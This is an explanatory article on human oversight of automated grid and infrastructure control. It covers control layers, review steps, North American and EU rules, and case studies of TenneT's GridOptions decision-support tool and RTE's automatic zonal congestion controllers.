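# Human oversight of automated grid and infrastructure control

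## How grids are controlled and where people check the automation

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand every second, and automatic equipment does nearly all of this. It adjusts generators, disconnects faulty lines and corrects the frequency. People in control rooms set the goals, watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. The hardware and software that monitor and control the physical equipment are called operational technology, and waterworks, pipelines and factories depend on it in much the same way.

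People oversee an automated control system at the points where they can approve, question or stop its actions or a proposed change to it. Some of these checks stop harmful changes, but others produce little more than a signature. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the automatic layers do, and especially how fast they act.

### The layers and their speeds

All the generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), compares them to one large machine. Their speed determines the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe and Australia. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow and the frequency falls.

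The lowest layer of control consists of field devices, which include sensors, circuit breakers and the governors that regulate generators. This layer also includes protective relays, which automatically disconnect equipment when their measurements indicate a fault, and inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Inverters' behaviour depends on software. In each substation, small industrial computers collect readings and pass commands down to the devices. Above them is the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), through which a control room gathers data and operates equipment from a distance. The energy management system is a set of programs that turn those data into estimates, warnings and instructions. Many regions have two tiers of control room. In the scheme printed in IEEE Potentials (2017), an engineering magazine,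 the regional tier runs automatic generation control, the program that adjusts the output of power stations from minute to minute.

When a large power station is suddenly lost, the layers of control respond in sequence. First, the spinning mass of the remaining generators releases energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Within milliseconds to seconds, governors feed more energy to their machines, much as cruise control responds to a hill. In NERC's example of a disturbance in western North America, the frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. If the frequency drops too far, underfrequency relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Governors stop the fall but do not return the frequency to 60 hertz, which automatic generation control does over the following minutes.

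To do so it calculates the area control error (ACE), a running measure of how far one part of the grid is from meeting its obligations to the rest. Leaving aside corrections for faulty meters and clocks, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net interchange − scheduled net interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the power crossing the area's borders, with inflows counted as negative. B is the area's frequency bias, its agreed duty to support frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, and it is negative by convention. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 MW and is drawing 310 MW, at a frequency of 60.01 hertz and with a bias of −50. The first term is −10 and the second is −5. The error is therefore −10 − (−5) = −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. The software recalculates the error at least every six seconds and sends correcting signals to power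 stations without a person approving each one.

Some threats develop too fast for even the governors to handle, so engineers build special protection schemes that take drastic steps as soon as they detect a particular combination of failures. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) describes a scheme at the Bonneville Power Administration, in the north-western United States, that monitors about fifty high-voltage lines. Other schemes there can disconnect up to 2,700 MW of hydroelectric generation. After a severe outage, the control actions are complete in less than a second. The table compares typical times, most of them from NERC, with those for special schemes and operators taken from the National Research Council.

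| What acts | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds to a few seconds |
| Special protection schemes | Under a second |
| Inertia of spinning machines | 0–12 seconds |
| Governors and other primary control | First response in milliseconds to seconds; main effect at 10–60 seconds |
| SCADA polling of measurements | Every 2–6 seconds |
| Automatic generation control, with dispatchers' adjustments | 1–10 minutes |
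| Operators in a familiar emergency | A few minutes |
| Operators in an unfamiliar emergency | 15–30 minutes |
| Calling up and restoring reserves | 10 minutes to hours |

Grid instability can develop in seconds or tens of seconds, so an operator who needs 15 minutes to understand a new situation is too slow to stop it. Workshop slides by Johnson (2023) give an even longer time for operators, tens of minutes to hours.

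Operators can keep the grid in a state from which the fast layers can recover it. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, lists the tools for this. A state estimator calculates load and generation at every location, including where meters have failed. Contingency analysis works out what would happen if a given line or generator dropped out next. Alarms flag abnormal conditions, though a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of them. Some of the operators' tasks are so repetitive that attention drifts, and others are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career, yet must stay competent to do so.

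### Setpoints and parameters

People and programs alter a grid's behaviour by changing setpoints or parameters, and the difference matters for oversight. A setpoint is the value a controller has to reach, such as a power output or a voltage. A parameter is a stored setting that governs how a device behaves, such as the voltage at which it disconnects.

A wrong setpoint is usually easier to notice than a wrong parameter. If a dispatcher orders 800 MW from a station instead of 80, the output starts to climb and the area control error moves, so someone has a chance to catch the mistake. A wrong parameter may have no visible effect during normal operation. For example, the droop setting determines how strongly a governor reacts to a change in frequency. At the typical value of 5%, a generator would use its full output to counter a frequency deviation of 5%, or 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. A 100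 MW machine with spare capacity would therefore add about 3.3 MW if the frequency fell by 0.1 hertz. If an engineer misplaced the decimal point and entered 50%, the same machine would add only about 0.33 MW. No reading in the control room would reveal the error while the frequency held steady at 60 hertz. It would appear only when the grid needed the extra power and the generator supplied too little.

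On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia, and the resulting faults pulled the voltage down six times in about two minutes. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), attributes the loss of wind generation that followed to protection settings at eight wind farms. The turbines rode through the disturbances, but the settings made them cut their output once the number of dips within two minutes exceeded a pre-set limit. The state lost 456 MW of wind generation in less than seven seconds. Power surged in from neighbouring Victoria to fill the gap, and about 700 milliseconds after the last wind farm cut back, a special protection scheme disconnected the overloaded link. The frequency collapsed and some 850,000 customers lost their supply. AEMO's modelling indicates that without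 the loss of wind generation, the state would have stayed connected to Victoria and avoided the blackout.

At the polling rates usual in North America, a control room would have received a handful of fresh readings between the first wind farm's reduction and the separation from Victoria, and no operator could have used them. Review would have been useful much earlier, when somebody chose the number of dips. But a reviewer who checked that setting against the rules of the day might well have approved it. AGL, which owned some of the wind farms, maintained that they had performed in accordance with their design, the performance standards and their licences. An owner's claim about its own compliance deserves some caution, but AEMO itself found deficiencies in the standards and proposed changes to the licence conditions. Several wind farms changed the setting shortly after the separation. In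 the meantime, AEMO limited the output of the farms concerned to contain the effects of the bad setting.

Relay settings cause the same trouble on a smaller scale and far more often. A misoperation occurs when protection acts without cause, or acts late or not at all when it should. In the western North American grid, incorrect settings led to 88 misoperations in 2024, up from 55 in 2023, and accounted for 41% of the total, according to the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, the region's reliability body. WECC suggests that unfamiliar configuration in new digital relays and the departure of experienced staff may explain the rise. The overall misoperation rate nevertheless fell to 4.55% of protection operations, the lowest in five years. In the area covered by ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*, another of the six North American reliability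 regions, failed relays caused more misoperations (29 of 133) than incorrect settings did (23). Both sets of figures count errors that got past whatever review took place and exclude those that reviewers caught. They therefore establish that wrong settings regularly reach the field, but they can't be used to judge how good the reviewers are.

### Where review happens

A review step is any point at which a person or program may approve, reject or question an action or change. On a grid, these steps occur in four places.

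- **Approval of a live action.** An operator decides whether to open a breaker, redirect power or cut off load, often on the advice of software and with minutes to spare at best.
- **Approval of a planned change.** Engineers check new relay settings, inverter parameters or software before anyone applies them. Hanson (2025), in *2024 Misoperations Report Highlights and Trends*, recommends written standards for this work: engineers should confirm that the model of the network's faults is correct and that settings on neighbouring relays fit together. MRO, the reliability body for the American Midwest and part of Canada, points to a practical weakness, which is that compressed construction schedules can leave too little time to validate a protection scheme.
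- **Automated validation.** A program compares a proposed value with permitted limits, or simulates the grid with the change in place, and rejects what fails.
- **Monitoring after the change.** People or programs watch how the equipment behaves and reverse the change if it goes badly. After a misoperation, the North American standard *PRC-004-6 — Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* obliges owners either to write a corrective action plan and assess whether it applies at other locations, or to declare why they will take no further action.

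Monitoring works well for setpoints but poorly for dormant parameters, because a device with a bad droop setting looks healthy while the grid is calm. Oversight of these parameters therefore depends heavily on approval and validation beforehand. These checks matter even more for remote updates, which change parameters or software over a network, because one update may reach many devices before a disturbance has tested any of them.

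A human *in the loop* must approve an action before it happens, while a human *on the loop* watches the automation act and may intervene. Researchers also use finer scales, known as levels of automation. The same control room operator can be in the loop for a switching order, which the operator has to confirm, and on the loop for automatic generation control. Nobody is in either position when a relay or special protection scheme acts. The human decision came earlier, possibly by years, when engineers chose and checked the settings.

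Newer software makes this distinction more important. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision-support systems that could give operators recommendations in real time. The US Department of Energy is funding such tools, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) reports that utilities already use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

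In joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, suggest feeding recommendations from advice-only systems into the existing process for approving changes. They would limit the use of systems that act on equipment directly without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They propose using safety thresholds and readings from separate sensors to trigger human involvement, which helps only if the person has enough time to respond.

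### A yardstick for review steps

Whether a review step stops harmful changes depends on three things that people easily run together, and a simple product keeps them apart:

chance of stopping a harmful change = r × d × b

Here r is the chance that the change reaches a reviewer. It may not, because an urgent fix may skip the queue, a manufacturer may send an update that the grid operator never sees, or the change may have a risk class (a label such as high, low or no impact) that exempts it from review. d is the chance that a reviewer who receives the change recognises it as harmful, and b is the chance that a change recognised as harmful is blocked before it does damage, which takes authority as well as speed. Each factor assumes that the previous stage succeeded, so the three can be multiplied even if they are not independent.

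If half of harmful changes reach the reviewer (r = 0.5), the reviewer recognises 70% of those (d = 0.7), and 80% of the resulting objections succeed, human approval stops 28 of every 100 harmful changes. These values are invented. Of the other 72 changes, 50 never reach the reviewer, 15 are missed, and 7 are recognised but go ahead because the objection comes too late or carries no force. Better training that raised d to 0.9 would raise the total stopped to 36. Sending every change to the reviewer would raise it to 56 if the reviewer stayed as attentive, but the extra work would probably reduce attention. Much of the disagreement over human approval is about how far d falls as r rises.

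The formula helps identify the weak factor in a review step. For an operator watching South Australia's wind farms in real time, b was practically zero, however alert the operator was. An engineer reviewing the turbine settings in advance had plenty of time, so the uncertain factors are r and d. A review step should count as a real check only when all three factors are high enough to give it a substantial chance of stopping a harmful change before the damage occurs. The formula predicts nothing until someone supplies the numbers, and it ignores the harm caused when a reviewer delays or rejects a good change. That harm can be serious on a grid, where withholding an action may also do damage.

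There are three views on where to focus oversight of automated grid control. Some people think a trained person should approve each consequential action. Others would let automation act and involve people only in the exceptions. A third group would rely on fixed limits and independent protection, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention. These groups disagree about whether operators notice when a recommendation is wrong, and whether they have the information and time to step in, a question that the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal made pressing. They also disagree about whether changes labelled routine are low risk, who can see and stop a remote change, and whether an automated review errs independently of the system it reviews.

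## The case for having a trained person approve each consequential action

Supporters of human approval want a trained person to agree to each consequential action before an automated grid takes it, such as splitting a substation in two, cutting off customers, or changing the logic that a controller will follow from then on. They do not want this for every action, because automatic generation control recalculates its error at least 14,400 times a day and a relay trips faster than anyone could read a request for permission.

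When software cannot act without approval, every action covered by the rule reaches a reviewer, and an operator with the authority to refuse can stop a harmful one by withholding consent. In the product r × d × b, this puts r (the chance that the action reaches a reviewer) and b (the chance that the reviewer can block it) close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on d, the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm. An operator who only watches the automation has to notice the problem and then stop it in time. Requiring approval keeps this advantage only as long as the grid can safely wait for a decision.

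### What a person adds

Software checks a plan against a model of the grid, but people know things that aren't in the model. Suppose a program recommends closing a breaker to relieve an overloaded line. The calculation is correct and the database lists the breaker as available, but a crew has just phoned the operator to report that its mechanism is sticking. The operator would refuse the plan, while a second program would approve it because it relies on the same database.

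Requiring approval also establishes who is responsible. In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," meaning the physical safety of people and property around the equipment. Someone who must answer for a switching order has a reason to ask questions before giving it. If that person lacks the information to decide differently, their approval determines who gets blamed but doesn't make the grid safer.

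Operators who make decisions every day are more likely to be able to make them when the software fails, and the agencies count this among the benefits of keeping a human in the loop. They also warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need in an outage, and that staff may misinterpret an AI system's output. Whether approving actions maintains an operator's skills probably depends on what the approval involves. Operators practise planning if they work out a switching plan themselves and compare it with the software's version, but not if they only press "accept", and a rule that requires approval does not distinguish between the two.

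### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

The American and Australian agencies wrote their guidance with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice to owners of critical infrastructure, mainly about machine learning, large language models and AI agents, though the agencies say owners may also apply it to older kinds of automation.

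The agencies cite safety and latency as reasons to limit AI's direct control of equipment without a human in the loop. An AI system may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial control. When AI is changing the control logic itself, they suggest using thresholds and separate sensor readings to trigger human involvement. For example, a program that retunes a voltage controller might be free to make small adjustments but have to stop for an engineer's approval when a new value would leave an agreed range or when a separate meter's reading didn't match the program's data.

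CISA and ASD's ACSC give their firmest warning about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their concern is that a model may fabricate a plausible answer and give an operator false information. They give no error rate, so it is hard to say how much more reliable a model would have to be to change their view. They note that language models typically run on business networks, while smaller predictive models work closer to the equipment.

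The same guidance contains much of the case against relying on approval. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, and false alarms from an AI system can add to operators' mental load and lead to further mistakes. Operators also need to understand a recommendation to judge it, and the agencies call it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial equipment. They recommend that staff learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They also recommend that owners keep the ability to switch off AI features that a manufacturer has built into its products, and that every process using AI be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

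These precautions are sensible, but they are based on expert judgement rather than measurements of how often a person in the loop catches an error.

### Operators' authority in North America

North American grid operators already have much of the authority that this view requires. NERC's standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the grid to staff their real-time desks with certified system operators, who must pass an exam and maintain their certification through continuing education. Standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to keep their areas reliable by acting directly or instructing others. They must also give their system operators authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment, so an operator can refuse to let a technician take a monitoring system out of service at a bad time.

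Companies that receive an operating instruction must carry it out unless it is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. This exception adds another human check because staff at a power station may know that a machine cannot safely do what the control room has asked. Under standard COM-002, the recipient of a spoken instruction normally repeats it back and the sender confirms that this is correct. This catches instructions that were misheard, but it does not show whether the original instruction was a mistake.

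These duties apply whether a plan came from a colleague or a computer. They secure the operator's authority to refuse, which raises b. Their effect on d is less clear. An examination can show that an operator understands the grid, but it does not measure how often the operator would spot a bad recommendation from a particular program.

NERC took up AI more directly in November 2024, when it published a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time system operations. The paper is advisory, so NERC can't penalise a company for ignoring it. A binding standard does not appear to be close. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft from August, lists AI tools, cloud technologies and computational loads among the subjects that will take up most of its standards work over the next three years. It schedules nine projects for completion before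 a new procedure for writing standards takes effect in the second half of 2027. One covers cloud services and another covers computational loads, but none covers AI in control rooms. Any proposal on that subject would probably have to go through the new procedure and then pass an industry ballot. Completed projects have needed two ballots on average, and NERC reports that projects now in development are on track for three or more.

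### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further and written human oversight into law. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Much depends on the term "safety component", which the Act defines as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect physical integrity, health or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and systems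 for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

An AI system that forecasts electricity prices or schedules office staff at a utility clearly falls outside the category, and one that detects an overheating transformer and disconnects it very likely falls inside. An AI system that runs part of the grid is harder to classify. If the grid cannot function without it, the recital seems to exclude it, even though its failure could endanger people, which would bring it under the definition in the Act itself. The definition should prevail because it is the binding text, but a supplier could use the wording to argue otherwise. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a person's assessment. A supplier might try to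 claim this exemption for software that only recommends a switching plan.

Article 14 sets out what oversight means for a high-risk system. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
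- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 would allow an AI system to control a grid without a person approving every action, provided that an operator was watching and could understand and stop it. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data.

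The duty to address automation bias is the weakest of these. A supplier can meet much of it with a warning and a training course, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. Experiments with operators provide better evidence on this than the law does.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, so as of December 2026 infrastructure operators have about a year to prepare. Most systems that enter service before the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

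### GridOptions, a tool that leaves the choice to the operator

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, has one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how it helps operators prevent congestion, in which more power would flow through a line than the line can safely carry. Operators can relieve congestion by paying power stations to change their output, or at little cost by reconfiguring substations to redirect the flow. The lines entering a substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars, which are joined by switches called couplers. Opening a coupler separates the busbars and forces power to take other routes.

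The possibilities multiply quickly. The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with many new solar parks, and allows at most three open couplers at once. If each substation has one coupler, there are 130 ways to choose which to open. If each substation could also divide its lines between the busbars in ten ways, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be 87,691 layouts to consider for every hour of the day. No operator could work through them by hand. The software narrows them down as follows:

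1. On the evening before the day in question, it loads a model of the grid and the forecasts of supply and demand.
2. It discards layouts in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid. For the rest, it uses a fast, simplified calculation to estimate the load on each line, both with all equipment working (the N-0 case) and after the loss of any one element (N-1).
3. It keeps layouts that stay within safe limits for long stretches of the day.
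4. It combines these into strategies, each of which is a schedule stating which layout to use at each hour. It scores them on line loading in the two cases, the number of times at which operators must switch, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching between layouts.
5. It groups similar strategies and picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
6. It recalculates the loads for those strategies with the more exact simulator that TenneT uses in its daily operations.
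7. It displays the results, and the operator chooses.

In the fourth step, the program has to compare conflicting goals. It gives each goal a weight, adds up the weighted penalties and finds the strategy with the lowest total. In a simplified example with invented penalties, strategy A requires no switching but leaves the lines heavily loaded, so it scores 0.9 for loading and 0 for switching. Strategy B relieves the lines through some switching and scores 0.5 and 0.4. With weights of 0.8 on loading and 0.2 on switching, B wins with a total of 0.48 against 0.72. With the weights swapped, A wins with 0.18 against 0.42. Neither set of weights is correct in itself, so GridOptions draws many sets at random and keeps good strategies for a range of them, which leaves the decision about priorities to the operator.

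The operator first sees a table of strategies by hour of the day. For each strategy and hour, it shows the highest line loading in the N-0 and N-1 cases, how many substations need changing and how many couplers would be open. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. The table includes the default strategy of keeping all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is feasible. If an alternative removes the red hours, the operator weighs that benefit against the extra switching. The operator can open a detailed list of line loadings for any hour, and then a drawing of each substation that shows which switches would move. The software does not operate the switches itself. If the operator chooses a strategy, people carry it out, for example by giving switching directions over the telephone.

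Viebahn and colleagues, several of whom work for TenneT, report that simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies operators often consider, but they do not show that comparison. They leave a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

Human approval also limited what the tool could offer. Generating new strategies every evening would have taken too long and overloaded the operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can apply it. TenneT therefore first deployed GridOptions with a fixed shortlist. The software searches for new strategies offline, using past days, and the developers update the list perhaps once a month after evaluating the candidates with the operators. Each day, the tool only recalculates how the listed strategies would perform.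 The grid may run less efficiently, since the best strategy for a given day may not be on the list, but operators have time to study each strategy before they have to choose one under pressure.

GridOptions also shows how a plan that works in the model can be wrong for the real grid. Its forecasts are usually flawed to some degree. The first version did not account for differences in voltage and phase angle, which can determine whether an operator can switch a coupler. It also did not rule out switches that nobody can operate remotely, though the display marks them at the operators' request. Showing several options doesn't solve every such problem, because they all rely on the same forecast and grid model. If the forecast misses a surge of solar power, every row in the table will be wrong in a similar way, and comparing the rows will not reveal the error.

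### The user study

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators in its user group, one at a time, in the control room. In the first round, each operator filled in a questionnaire on trust and attempted 11 small tasks. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed. Three operators returned for a second round, in which they used the tool freely on a few broader tasks and rated its usability and the workload. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent results in the first round and the third for weaker ones.

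| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is lighter) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between users | 99.3 | 3 |

None of the operators failed a task. Four completed every task unaided, two needed help only with the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but saw potential in them for their own work.

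The study shows that experienced operators can use the tool with little effort, but Viebahn and colleagues never showed them a poor recommendation, so it did not test whether they can catch the tool's mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this, propose such a test for later work, and add that the results might have differed under a heavier workload or more stress. They also suggest that showing evidence for and against several options can reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI. That is plausible, since an operator who must choose among strategies has to compare them, whereas a single recommendation can be approved without any comparison. Testing it would require including a bad strategy among the options and counting how many operators choose it.

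A workload score of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. It may mean that the display makes checking easy, or that the operators did little checking. The recordings offer one small hint, which is that operators sometimes skipped the final drawing of exactly which switches would move because they already knew the answer. This was their only departure from the expected sequence. The shortcut is reasonable with a fixed shortlist, but if TenneT moved to new strategies each day, it would remove a check that the operators needed.

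The time available for checking also varies. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on two control room sessions in which TenneT's operators described their reasoning aloud. A day ahead, operators have time to explore, but the forecasts are uncertain. Close to real time, the forecasts are better, but the time pressure is much greater. Operators who must approve each action therefore have to decide either with less information than they would like or with little time to use the information they have.

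At present, the software offers advice but the operator cannot steer its search. Koster and colleagues propose replacing this arrangement with a different kind of cooperation for each period. A day ahead, the operator would ask for plans suited to several weather forecasts and look for one that worked under more than one forecast. During the day, the operator would fix part of a plan and have the software recalculate the rest, repeating this until a set of staged measures was ready. After a sudden outage, the operator would limit the search to one region and to less than five minutes, to settle quickly on a single plan. The researchers have not yet tested these designs on operators. In an emergency, the operator would still have the final say, but would have far less time to compare alternatives than a day ahead.

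## The case for letting automation act and people supervise the exceptions

Supporters of this view point out that relays, automatic generation control and other automation have run most of the grid for decades without anyone approving each action. They want people to set the goals and limits and deal with the cases the automation cannot handle. They argue that requiring approval for everything else would use up the attention those cases need.

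The number of decisions is also growing. *Tutorial on Congestion Control in Multi-Area Transmission Grids* (2023) argues that manual and semi-automated methods of relieving congestion do not scale to the huge number of small renewable generators. RTE (2025), the operator of the French transmission grid, expects to redispatch 4–8 TWh a year by 2035, up from nearly 2 TWh in 2024. Redispatch means changing generators' planned output to keep lines within their limits. The number of decisions may not grow in proportion to the energy, but RTE expects much of the extra flexibility to come from wind and solar farms, and France has many more of those than nuclear plants.

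### Too many instructions for one reviewer

In many electricity markets, a program recalculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce. Suppose each run produces 1,000 instructions, a reasonable number given that ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units in Texas. If one person had to approve every instruction, they would receive 144,000 in a 12-hour shift. They would have 0.3 seconds for each, so in practice they would approve each run without reading it.

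If a proper check takes a minute, the same person can check 720 instructions per shift, or 0.5% of the total. Supporters of supervision by exception would have software choose which ones. If it flagged one instruction in 1,000, the reviewer would receive 144 per shift, or one every five minutes. In the product r × d × b, flagging lowers r, because the reviewer sees fewer of the harmful instructions, but raises d, because each one gets more attention. With invented values of 0.6 for r, 0.8 for d and 0.9 for b, the arrangement stops 43% of harmful instructions. Sending everything to the reviewer makes r equal to 1, but if d then falls to 0.02, less than 2% are stopped. The comparison depends heavily on how well the software flags harmful instructions, because any that look ordinary would never reach the reviewer.

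Supporters of human approval ask for it only on consequential actions, so the total number of automated actions is not an argument against their position. The two sides disagree mainly about actions such as curtailing a wind farm or reconfiguring a substation, which are important enough to warrant a human decision but may soon be too frequent for a person to approve each one.

### Levels of automation

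The usual vocabulary for this dispute comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. In the form that later became standard, they are roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
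3. The computer narrows the alternatives down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
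10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

TenneT's GridOptions is at level 3 because it offers a shortlist and leaves the choice to the operator. A rule that requires approval for consequential actions limits them to level 5 or below, while supervision by exception starts at level 6 or 7. The value of a veto at level 6 depends on the length of the countdown, since ten seconds is no use to an operator who needs several minutes to understand the situation.

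A single number cannot fully describe how automated a system is, since the system may do one part of a job automatically and leave another to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separate four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each. GridOptions gathers and analyses information almost entirely by itself, shares the decision with the operator, and leaves the action to people. A protective relay performs all four functions automatically.

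This separation helps the case for more automation, because a utility can fully automate the analysis and still leave the decision to people. But Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. An operator who no longer approves each switching action still has to know which switches the software has just moved, for instance before sending a crew to work on a line.

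### Systems that already act without approval

People decide how much reserve automatic generation control can call on, which power stations take part and what exchanges with neighbouring areas to schedule. They can also suspend the program and give instructions by hand. The equipment that responds is changing too. According to RTE, batteries now provide 40–50% of France's primary reserve, the power that must be available within 30 seconds. Ten years ago, conventional power stations had to set aside capacity for it.

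In five-minute market dispatch, a program takes generators' offers, expected demand and network limits, and looks for the cheapest combination of generation that keeps the lines within those limits. In a hypothetical example, a city needs 150 MW. A cheap generator can reach it only through a line rated at 100 MW, and an expensive one next to the city doesn't need that line. The program orders 100 MW from the first and 50 MW from the second. If someone has entered the line's rating as 1,000 MW, the program orders all 150 MW from the cheap generator and overloads the line.

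People still decide a great deal by writing the market rules, setting the network limits and correcting bad data, and they can override the dispatch result. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes how operators schedule maintenance outages and plan the network to withstand the unexpected loss of any single element. The dispatch program works within these conditions.

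Underfrequency relays and special protection schemes disconnect load or generation faster than any operator could, so the case for automating this step is very strong. Engineers choose the thresholds, the amount to disconnect and which customers lose supply first. Operators can arm or disarm some schemes as conditions change, and they decide when it is safe to reconnect.

**Zonal congestion control.** French dispatchers have traditionally relieved overloaded lines themselves. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) lists their methods: redirecting flows, asking producers or consumers to change what they put into or take from the grid, and limiting renewable generation when necessary. RTE has begun to give part of this work to automatic controllers called NAZA (new adaptive zonal automata), each covering a small area of the grid.

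Straub, Olaru and colleagues (2018), in *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment*, explain why a person would struggle to do the job. Their design, which they tested in simulation on a zone in central France, relies on this approximation:

new flow on a line = measured flow + the sum of (sensitivity × change in power) over all locations

The sensitivity is the share of each additional megawatt generated at a location that flows along the line. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW is carrying 108 MW, and a wind farm has a sensitivity of 0.8 for that line. Cutting the farm's output by 10 MW reduces the flow by 8 MW and clears the overload. If the farm's sensitivity for a neighbouring line is −0.3, the same cut adds 3 MW there, which may overload that line. The simulated zone had 22 lines, 11 places where the controller could curtail generation,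 and one battery.

Every two seconds, the controller measures the flows, predicts them over the coming period, and looks for the least costly combination of battery use and curtailment that respects the limits. It sends the first set of orders and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Engineers call this model predictive control. The prediction has to extend far enough ahead to account for curtailment, which takes 45 seconds, while a battery responds in about one second.

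That delay leaves very little time for approval. In one example from Straub and colleagues, a line can tolerate a 15 MW overload for one minute after an incident. If only curtailment can remove the overload, someone has to give the order within the first 15 seconds. Otherwise the line disconnects automatically and its power moves to other lines, which may also overload. An operator might approve one obvious cut in that time, but could hardly compare its effects on 22 lines.

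The controllers in service follow the same principle. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, describes three layers of control at RTE. Protection in the substations acts in milliseconds. The zonal controller covers about ten substations and acts in seconds. Above it, the control centre works over minutes to days and gives the controller its setpoints. People thus keep the wider view and choose the goals. They also set the penalties for the different options, for example a higher one for curtailment than for battery use, and the controller will apply these penalties thousands of times.

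Deployment is past the experimental stage but still modest. RTE's joint review with the French state (2026) counts 8 controllers at the end of 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. The French energy regulator CRE's *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025) counts 15 at the end of 2024 and sets a target of 50 more from 2025 to 2028.

RTE now builds less grid than it would need to carry all renewable output at all times, and accepts some curtailment instead. CRE reports that this saved about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024, for roughly €15 million a year in curtailment costs. The saving comes from the whole policy, not the controllers alone, but the policy depends on curtailing quickly and by the right amount. Operators' earlier standing policies were cruder, cutting all or half of a site's generation.

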